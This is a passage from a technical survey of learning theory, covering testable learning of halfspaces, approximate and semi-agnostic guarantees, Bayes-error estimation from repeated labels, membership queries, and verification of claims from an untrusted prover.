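for any constant α below 2, provided that ε is at most 1/(log n)^(½+β) for some constant β > 0. With ε = 1/log n, the exponent of n grows almost as fast as log n, so the time is superpolynomial. For a fixed ε such as 0.01, the condition fails once n is large enough, and only the statistical query bound describes how the time grows with n.

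In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems, including some versions of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack works on module lattices, whose vectors are algebraically related. Anthropic reported no improved attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices. Goel and colleagues' bound still stands because their assumption concerns the unstructured version, in which the vectors are random and independent. CIRG also mentions classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, but these too apply to structured lattices and are only slightly subexponential.

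*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) comes closer, with an algorithm for unstructured LWE that runs in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). For large n, this is slower than 2^(n^γ) for every γ below 1, so it is consistent with the assumption. It also covers different parameters. When q is polynomial in n, the algorithm requires errors smaller than any fixed power of n, and it needs a larger q to handle errors of order √n.

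### Halfspaces with a threshold

*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* extends certification to halfspaces that do not pass through the origin. The running time depends on the halfspace's bias γ, the probability that it gives a Gaussian input the rarer label. A halfspace that labels 1% of inputs +1 has γ = 0.01, and its boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the origin. With β = 1 − 2η₀, the algorithm uses

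n^(Õ(1/β²) · polylog(min{1/ε, 1/γ})) · poly(1/ε)

examples and runs in time polynomial in that number. The minimum appears because a bias below ε hardly matters. Giving every Gaussian input the more common label then costs less than ε.

The algorithm again cuts the space into strips parallel to the candidate's boundary. It checks that each strip contains the right share of the inputs and that the low-degree moments within it are nearly Gaussian. A third test uses the labels through the product h(x)·y, which is +1 where the candidate h is right and −1 where it is wrong. Under Massart noise, the average of this product at any input is at least β if h is the true halfspace. The test checks that, for every low-degree polynomial q, the average of h(x)·y·q(x)² is at least about β times the average of q(x)². If another halfspace had lower error, h would be wrong more often than right on the region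 where the two disagree, and a suitable q² concentrated on that region would make the test fail.

To make this work for a biased halfspace, the polynomial bounds have to be accurate relative to the region's small probability. The new bounds need a degree only polylogarithmic in 1/γ, whereas bounds with an ordinary additive error would need a degree of order 1/γ².

Statistical query algorithms need an exponent of order log(min{1/ε, 1/γ}) even without a test, so some growth with the bias is probably unavoidable. With a test, they also need an exponent of nearly 1/β². This quantity rises from 4 at 25% noise to 2,500 at 49% noise, so certification takes far more computation even before the labels are completely random.

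### Accepting a multiple of opt

An algorithm can also run in polynomial time without any assumption on the noise, if the analyst accepts an error bound that is a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. For halfspaces through the origin and Gaussian inputs, *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* and *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* both give algorithms that achieve error O(opt) + ε for arbitrary labels in time polynomial in n and 1/ε.

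The constant factor comes from a cruder comparison with the best halfspace v*. The error of the candidate v is at most opt plus the fraction of inputs on which v and v* disagree. If the angle between them is at most a constant times opt, and a test certifies that the disagreement is at most a constant times the angle, the total is O(opt) + ε. This bound counts every disagreement as a mistake by the candidate, whereas Goel and colleagues also count the disagreements where the candidate is right, but it allows much simpler tests, which use products of at most four coordinates.

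If acceptance guarantees err(h) ≤ k·opt + ε for some factor k, then

opt ≥ (err(h) − ε)/k.

Suppose the held-out error is accurately measured at 0.25 and ε = 0.01. The value k = 3 is only an illustration, because the polynomial-time papers state their bounds as O(opt) without giving the constants.

| Guarantee after acceptance | opt is at least | Excess error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| opt + ε | 0.24 | 0.01 |
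| 1.1·opt + ε | 0.218 | 0.032 |
| 3·opt + ε | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With a factor of 3, acceptance rules out a perfect classifier in the class, which is what the learner missed in Case A. But a halfspace with 8% error may exist, so more than two thirds of the observed error could be avoidable, and the analyst still doesn't know whether to change the algorithm or the class. With a factor of 1.1, a better algorithm for the same class could remove at most 3.2 percentage points of error, so the rest comes from the class or the noise.

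A factor of 3 also means that acceptance can never prove a lower bound on opt above 1/6. The bound is err(h)/3, and the useful range of err(h) ends at ½ because a classifier with a higher error can be improved by reversing its predictions. The fast testers avoid the coin-flip lower bound because their guarantee is weaker. When the labels are coin flips, 3·opt is 1.5, so every classifier meets the guarantee.

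For halfspaces with a threshold, *Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) guarantees only an error of Õ(√opt) + ε in polynomial time and leaves open whether O(opt) + ε is achievable. If the hidden factors are 1 and ε is 0.01, an error of 0.25 would imply only that opt is at least 0.24², or about 0.058.

A guarantee with a factor close to 1 is more informative but takes longer to achieve. In *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the term "semi-agnostic" for learning with error (1 + c)·opt + ε. For intersections of k halfspaces, the exponent of n for their learner with a test is Õ(k³/c⁴), independent of ε. They also prove that semi-agnostic learning of halfspaces by statistical queries needs an exponent of order 1/c² when ε ≤ c, even with Gaussian inputs and no test.

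Whether the factor saves time depends on the error rate. For one halfspace and c = 0.1, the stated exponent for the semi-agnostic guarantee is of order 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. At a held-out error of 0.25, the standard pair with guarantee opt + 0.032 gives the same lower bound of 0.218 on opt, with an exponent of only order 1,000. At a held-out error of 0.02, the factor does save time. With ε = 0.001, the semi-agnostic guarantee implies that opt is at least 0.0173. To match that, the standard pair would need ε = 0.0027 and an exponent above 100,000.

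### Accepting more input distributions

Like a universal tester, the semi-agnostic test accepts a whole family of marginals, those that are smooth relative to the Gaussian. Formally, a distribution Q is (q, σ)-smooth with respect to P if

Q(E) ≤ (1/σ)·P(E)^(1/q)

for every event E. A Gaussian whose mean has moved by one standard deviation is smooth with q = 2 and σ ≈ 0.61. An event with probability one in a million under the original Gaussian then has probability at most about 0.0017.

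A test can safely accept a wider family only if the learner also succeeds on it. Relative to uniform inputs, the density 2x in the threshold example is smooth with q = 1 and σ = ½, and the fixed grid of cut-offs still works. The inputs in Case A are also smooth, but with σ = 0.01, and the grid fails on them. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this failure by building their partition of the space from the observed inputs. For thresholds, this would be like placing the cut-offs where the data are. The running time grows quasi-polynomially in 1/(σε), which is faster than any polynomial, so heavily concentrated inputs make learning slower but not impossible.

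*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first tolerant testers, which accept input distributions within a total variation distance of order ε from a Gaussian or from the uniform distribution on {±1}^n. The method repeatedly finds a polynomial whose average square is too large on the sample and removes the inputs responsible. In the earlier example of the faulty sensor, it would remove the readings of 1,000 first. Goel and colleagues adapted their spectral test from this method.

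For halfspaces, the tolerant tester–learner pair runs in time n^Õ(1/ε⁴), compared with n^Õ(1/ε²) for the standard pair. At ε = 0.1, the exponent rises from on the order of 100 to on the order of 10,000.

Neither relaxation formally covers data stored with finitely many digits. The set of values that a computer can store has probability 0 under any Gaussian, so such data are at total variation distance 1 from every Gaussian and are not smooth relative to one. In practice, fine rounding barely changes the averages that the tests compute, so the tests are still likely to accept, although the theorems do not guarantee this.

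## Checks that need more than a fixed labelled sample

The tests so far use a sample with one label per input. An analyst who can get several labels for the same input can measure the noise directly. Other analysts can choose inputs and ask for their labels, or get help from a company that has more data and computing power but may not be honest.

### Repeated labels

Let p(x) be the probability that input x gets the label +1. The best prediction for x is the more likely label, which is wrong with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). The average of this minimum over the inputs is the Bayes error, which is never higher than opt.

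*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to estimate the Bayes error, averaging the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x) over n random inputs for which p(x) is given. The calculation needs neither a classifier nor the inputs themselves, so a hospital could do it from its doctors' stated probabilities without releasing patient records. Each averaged value lies between 0 and ½, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 4,600 inputs give an estimate within 0.01 of the Bayes error with 95% confidence, whatever the inputs' distribution or dimension.

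In practice p(x) is unknown, so people usually estimate it by the fraction of +1 labels among m independent labels for x. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the resulting estimate of the Bayes error is, on average, never above the true value. With few labels it can be far too low. When m = 1, the fraction is always 0 or 1, so the estimated error is 0. If p(x) = 0.25 for every input, the Bayes error is 0.25, but the estimate averages 0.19 with two labels per input, 0.22 with five and 0.245 with ten.

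An estimate of the Bayes error that is too low is still safe to use for diagnosis, because it remains a lower bound on opt. Suppose a classifier has a held-out error of 0.25 on 18,500 examples, and the Bayes error is estimated as 0.24 from another 4,600 inputs with ten labels each. Allowing 0.01 for sampling error in each figure, the classifier's true error is at most 0.26 and opt is at least 0.23. The classifier's true error therefore exceeds opt by at most 0.03, with at least 90% confidence.

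The same calculation shows that no classifier, even one from a richer class, has an error below 0.23 on these data, so the remedy is better measurements or cleaner labels. Acceptance by a tester–learner pair cannot establish this lower bound.

A low Bayes error is less informative. The table compares Cases A and B of the threshold example with the earlier noise-free example whose labels change sign three times.

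| Data | Held-out error | Bayes error | opt | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Three changes of sign, no noise | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Labelling the same input several times identifies Case B, because the labels disagree only in that case. In the other two cases they agree, so repeated labels cannot show whether the learner failed or the hypothesis class is too simple.

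How far the estimate falls short depends on how many inputs have p(x) near ½. If the noise rate is 25% everywhere, Ushio and colleagues' bound on the average shortfall is 0.375/m with m labels per input, or 0.0075 when m is 50. If the analyst knows only that the Bayes error is at most 0.25, the paper's general bound allows a shortfall of about 0.135 with 50 labels per input.

For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with about 50 labels each, the general bound is 0.00276, compared with 0.557 from the earlier analysis. Even the new bound is of little use for these data, because the estimate can be too low by at most the Bayes error itself, and a trained network already has an error of only 0.0005.

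### Annotators who are noisier than the data

The repeated labels must be as noisy as the labels in the data. In CIFAR-10, the original labels in effect describe the photographs before they were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The annotators who supplied the repeated labels saw only the shrunken versions, which are harder to recognise, and they disagreed more. As a result, the estimated Bayes error was higher than the error of a trained network, which is impossible for the true Bayes error.

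Too high an estimate can lead to the wrong diagnosis. If the labels in the data have 10% noise but the annotators have 24%, the analyst in the example above would conclude that an error of 0.25 was close to the lowest possible, although opt might be 0.10. A classifier with an error clearly below the estimate would expose the mistake, as the network did for CIFAR-10, but an analyst with only one failed classifier has no such warning. Annotators who are more careful than the original labellers cause less harm, because their labels give a valid but weak bound.

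Some annotators give the probability that an input's label is +1 instead of choosing a label. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the inputs rated 0.7 have the label +1. Ushio and colleagues show that calibration is not enough to estimate the Bayes error accurately. Suppose the two labels are equally common and each input determines its label, but an annotator rates every input 0.5. The ratings are perfectly calibrated, but they give an estimate of 0.5 when the Bayes error is 0.

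Calibrated ratings give an upper bound on the Bayes error, but a diagnosis needs a lower bound. The estimate they give is the lowest error of any classifier that sees only the rating, and such a classifier cannot beat the best one that sees the input.

Ushio and colleagues get a consistent estimate of the Bayes error when the ratings put the inputs in order of increasing p(x). An overcautious doctor who never goes above 0.8 or below 0.2 can satisfy this condition. Their method, isotonic calibration, also needs one real label per input. It sorts the inputs by rating and replaces the ratings with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the real labels in squared error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from the new ratings is within an unspecified constant times (n^(−1/3) + √(log(1/δ)/n)) of the Bayes error. For n = 10,000, n^(−1/3) is about 0.05. Random noise in the ratings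 with standard deviation σ adds a term proportional to σ to this bound, provided that the ratings rise fast enough with p(x).

### Why one label per input is not enough

Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, prove that no method can estimate the Bayes error at a guaranteed rate from an ordinary sample without repeated labels. For any method and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, … that tends to 0, however slowly, there is a data distribution on which the expected error of the method's estimate from n examples is at least a_n for infinitely many n.

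Two distributions show how a fixed labelled sample can be too small to estimate the Bayes error. Both have 10^12 equally likely inputs. In the first, each input has a fixed label, chosen in advance by a coin flip, so the Bayes error is 0. In the second, each example's label is a fresh coin flip, so the Bayes error is ½. A sample of 10,000 examples almost certainly contains no input twice, and without repeats, samples from the two distributions can't be told apart. Any estimate is then off by at least ¼ on average for at least one of them. The same argument works for a larger sample if the set of inputs is also made larger.

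Two labels for each of 20 inputs are enough to tell these distributions apart, because every pair agrees under the first, while the probability that all 20 pairs agree under the second is about one in a million.

The theorem does not apply to opt, the lowest error achievable within a class, when the class has finite VC dimension. An exhaustive search of such a class estimates opt at a known rate on any distribution. The Bayes error is harder to estimate because it is the lowest error achievable by any possible classifier.

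Convergence rates do exist if p(x) changes gradually with x, because a nearby input can then substitute for a repeated one. In *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) pair each input with a close neighbour and take half the average squared difference between their labels. For labels coded as 0 and 1, this estimates the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which lies between half the Bayes error and the Bayes error. If p(x) changes at a bounded rate, the estimate's error is at most on the order of n^(−2/d) in d ≥ 5 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, with a constant of 1, reducing that bound to 0.1 would take 10^50 examples. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) estimates the Bayes error itself under assumptions about the density of each class, but its estimate also converges more slowly as the dimension grows.

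### Asking for the labels of chosen inputs

A chemist who can synthesise and test any compound can choose which inputs to label. Learning theory calls a request for the label of a chosen input a membership query. In the standard model, the label is a fixed function f of the input, so repeating a query gives the same answer. The function f may lie outside the concept class, so opt, the lowest error achievable within the class, can still be high.

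Queries let the analyst choose training inputs that satisfy the learner's assumption. If the learner needs Gaussian inputs, the analyst can generate them, ask for their labels and train on the labelled examples. The classifier is then near-optimal on Gaussian inputs, but it may still fail on the inputs that occur in practice.

In Case A, for example, an analyst who trains the threshold learner on inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1] almost certainly gets the cut-off 0.51, which meets the guarantee on those inputs but has an error of 0.25 on the real inputs.

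Comparing the classifier's error on the two kinds of input would reveal this failure, but the errors can match even when the classifier is far from optimal. In the earlier noise-free example, labels are +1 only on [0.25, 0.5) and [0.75, 1]. On uniform inputs, the learner may return 0.25, one of the two best cut-offs, which has error 0.25. If a quarter of the real inputs lie in [0.5, 0.75) and the rest in [0.75, 1], the cut-off 0.25 again has error 0.25, but the cut-off 0.75 has error 0.

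The test therefore has to compare the errors of all classifiers in the class. Bun and colleagues turn this idea into a tester–learner pair with queries:

1. Test whether any classifier in the class has errors on the real and the generated inputs that differ by more than ε. Reject if one does.
2. Train the learner on generated inputs and obtain h, with excess error at most ε on those inputs.
3. Estimate h's error on both kinds of input, and reject if the estimates differ by more than ε/2. This step is necessary because h may lie outside the class.

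If no check rejects, h's error on the real inputs is at most ε above its error on the generated inputs. Its error on the generated inputs is at most ε above the lowest error in the class on those inputs, and that lowest error is at most ε above opt on the real inputs. So h's error on the real inputs is at most opt + 3ε, except with a small probability.

Step 1 compares errors, whereas the earlier tests of fooling distance compare how often classifiers output +1. Bun and colleagues reduce the first problem to the second by using queries to sort the inputs by label. They first check that +1 labels are about equally common among the real and the generated inputs. The last example already fails this check, because 75% of the real inputs are labelled +1 but only 50% of the uniform ones are.

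If the check passes, they build two mixed samples. One combines real inputs labelled +1 with generated inputs labelled −1, and the other does the opposite. Both keep the proportions of the generated data. If some classifier's error differs by more than 7ε between the real and the generated inputs, then on at least one mixed sample some classifier outputs +1 more than ε too often or too rarely. A test of fooling distance can detect this. (When one label is very rare, the method tests the real inputs directly instead.)

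Unlike L1 polynomial regression, this method can return a classifier from the class itself, so acceptance bounds opt from both sides.

For Gaussian inputs, the query-based pair for halfspaces uses n^Õ(1/ε²) examples and queries, as many as the usual moment test. Its running time has an extra term, (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶), which does not depend on the dimension. If ε = 0.1 and the hidden constants are 1, that term is 10^1,000,000.

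Bun and colleagues can still return a member of the class without queries, but with a weaker guarantee. They first use an ordinary tester–learner pair to get a classifier f̂ with error at most opt + ε. They then run the query-based method with f̂ in place of f, answering each query by computing f̂. The best member of the class disagrees with f̂ on at most 2·opt + ε of the inputs. The final classifier disagrees with f̂ only slightly more often, so adding f̂'s own error gives a total error of at most 3·opt + O(ε).

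### Why queries do not make testing fast

Queries can make learning much faster when the input distribution is known. A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits. An algorithm with queries can flip one bit at a time and check whether the label changes, and it learns k-juntas in time 2^O(k) times a polynomial in n when the input bits are uniformly random. Statistical query algorithms that use only random examples need time n^Ω(k). For n = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants, 2^k is about 1,000 and n^k is 10^30.

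*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, by Lange and Qiao, proves that the advantage of membership queries disappears once the learner must be paired with a tester. If a tester–learner pair with queries runs in time t, then some agnostic learner for the same class and marginal runs without queries in time polynomial in t.

The proof turns the pair into a refuter, which decides whether labels are random or match some classifier in the class. In its simplest form, the inputs are uniform strings of n bits, every classifier in the class outputs each label equally often, and the labels either match a classifier g exactly or are fair coin flips. The refuter has a fixed sample, so it cannot find out the true label of an input that the pair asks about. Lange and Qiao make up the answers:

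1. Assign each possible input a label by a coin flip, and call this random function f. In practice, the refuter flips each coin only when it needs the result.
2. Discard every example (x, y) whose label y differs from f(x).
3. Run the pair on part of the remaining sample, and answer its queries with f.
4. If the pair rejects, output "structure". If it returns a classifier, measure its error on the rest of the remaining sample. Output "structure" if the error is at most 0.1, and "noise" otherwise.

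The filtering makes the examples consistent with the made-up answers, because every remaining example has the label f(x).

Suppose the original labels are coin flips. Each example then survives the filter with probability ½ regardless of its input, so the remaining inputs are still uniform. Completeness requires the pair to accept them with high probability. But f is random, so its values on the training and queried inputs give no information about its values elsewhere. The returned classifier therefore has error near ½, and the refuter outputs "noise".

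Now suppose the labels match g. The remaining inputs are those on which f and g agree, about half of all strings. On these inputs g makes no mistakes, so opt is 0. The pair may reject because the inputs are no longer uniform, in which case the refuter outputs "structure". If the pair accepts, soundness requires it to return a classifier with error at most ε, and the refuter again outputs "structure".

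The general proof also covers labels that match g only approximately and classes whose labels are unbalanced. If the pair uses m examples and q queries, the refuter needs on the order of (m + 1/ε²)/ε + q examples. When inputs are n uniform bits, these numbers must be far below 2^(n/2) so that inputs almost never repeat. Kothari and Livni's conversion then turns the refuter into an agnostic learner, roughly cubing the number of examples.

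If sparse parities are as hard to learn as researchers conjecture, certifying a k-junta learner takes time n^Ω(k) even with queries. Lange and Qiao show that this remains true if the guarantee is c·opt + ε for any constant c. They also prove a version that doesn't rely on the conjecture, for algorithms that use queries only to estimate averages, such as how often flipping a given bit changes the label. When f is random, the share of +1 labels and averages over the original examples almost determine the query-based averages, so a refuter can supply them without queries.

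The proof still does not rule out a much faster pair with queries for monotone functions, because these functions are much harder to learn with a test than without one. Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries never give testable learners more than a polynomial speed-up. If true, this would rule out such a pair.

### Checking a claim from an untrusted prover

A client who cannot estimate opt may be able to check someone else's claim about it. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced a model for this, called PAC verification, in which a verifier with few labelled examples exchanges messages with a prover who has far more data and computing power. The verifier ends by rejecting or by returning a classifier from the class. The protocol must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

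- **Completeness:** if the prover follows the protocol, the verifier returns a classifier with error at most opt + ε.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, the verifier either rejects or returns a classifier with error at most opt + ε.

In the distribution-free version, both conditions hold for every data distribution, so a rejection is evidence that the prover did not follow the protocol. A tester–learner pair, by contrast, can reject because of the inputs.

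A verified classifier can also serve as a rival for diagnosing other learners for the same class. Its error is known to be within ε of opt, which is not known for an ordinary rival.

Bun and colleagues describe a protocol in which the prover sends a complete description of a data distribution D′, supposedly the true distribution D, and a classifier h′ that is supposedly the best in the class. The verifier does the following:

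1. Compute the lowest error of any classifier in the class on D′, and reject if h′ does not achieve it. This takes computation but no data.
2. Use labelled examples from D to test whether any classifier's error differs by more than ε/2 between D and D′. Reject if one does.
3. Otherwise, return h′.

If both checks pass, h′'s error on D is at most ε/2 above its error on D′, which is the lowest in the class on D′. That lowest error is at most ε/2 above opt on D. So h′'s error on D is at most opt + ε, even if D′ is not the true distribution.

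Suppose a company trains the threshold learner on Case A's data and claims that the cut-off 0.51 is optimal. If the company described the data accurately, it would fail step 1, because the cut-off 0.5075 has error 0. It could describe Case B instead, where 0.51 is the best cut-off. But on Case B the cut-off 0.5075 has an error of about 0.251, so the verifier finds a large difference in step 2 and rejects.

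Step 2 can take fewer examples than learning because it only has to detect whether one given description is wrong. Similarly, estimating every probability in a distribution over M known points takes at least on the order of M examples, but checking whether the distribution is uniform can take far fewer. A distribution that covers only half the points produces more repeated examples than a uniform one, and the difference is detectable after about √M draws.

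For unions of k intervals on a line, verification has the same square-root saving as testing the fooling distance. The verifier needs on the order of √k/ε² labelled examples, compared with √k/ε^2.5 in an earlier protocol by Mutreja and Shafer.

Bun and colleagues also give a protocol for unions of k disjoint rectangles in a fixed number n of dimensions. It uses k^(6/7)·logⁿ(k) examples, times a polynomial in 1/ε. For fixed ε, this grows more slowly than the number of examples needed for learning, which is of order k. However, because of the logarithmic factor, the bound in two dimensions, with natural logarithms and constants of 1, is below k only when k exceeds about 10^24.

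Verification can't use fewer examples than learning by much more than a factor of √d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Mutreja and Shafer proved that distribution-free verification of such a class takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. For halfspaces in 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 examples. Goldwasser and colleagues found classes whose verification takes nearly as many examples as learning.

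These protocols reduce the number of labelled examples the verifier needs, but not the amount of computation. In step 1, the verifier goes through every classifier in the class. For halfspaces, this is as slow as an exhaustive search over a sample. Bun and colleagues also assume that the honest prover knows the distribution exactly, and they don't try to limit the length of its message. They suspect that efficient protocols exist for their specific examples.

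In a testable version of verification, the verifier is required to accept an honest prover only when the inputs have an assumed marginal distribution, but soundness must still hold for every distribution. Bun and colleagues prove a lower bound for this version. In their proof, the analyst plays the prover and answers the verifier's questions as an honest prover would if the inputs had the assumed marginal and the labels were coin flips. Giving these answers requires no real data, but the verifier receives the real examples.

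If the real data have random labels, the verifier accepts a classifier with error ½. If some classifier in the class predicts the labels clearly better than guessing, the verifier must either reject or return a classifier with error clearly below ½. The verifier therefore tests on its own whether the labels are random, and it needs as many examples as that test does. If the Rademacher complexity R_m is above 4ε under the assumed marginal, for some m at least on the order of 1/ε⁴, the verifier needs on the order of √m examples.

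Under a Gaussian marginal, convex sets can fit random labels on exponentially many points. For a small fixed ε, a verifier for convex sets therefore needs 2^Ω(n) examples, however powerful the prover is.
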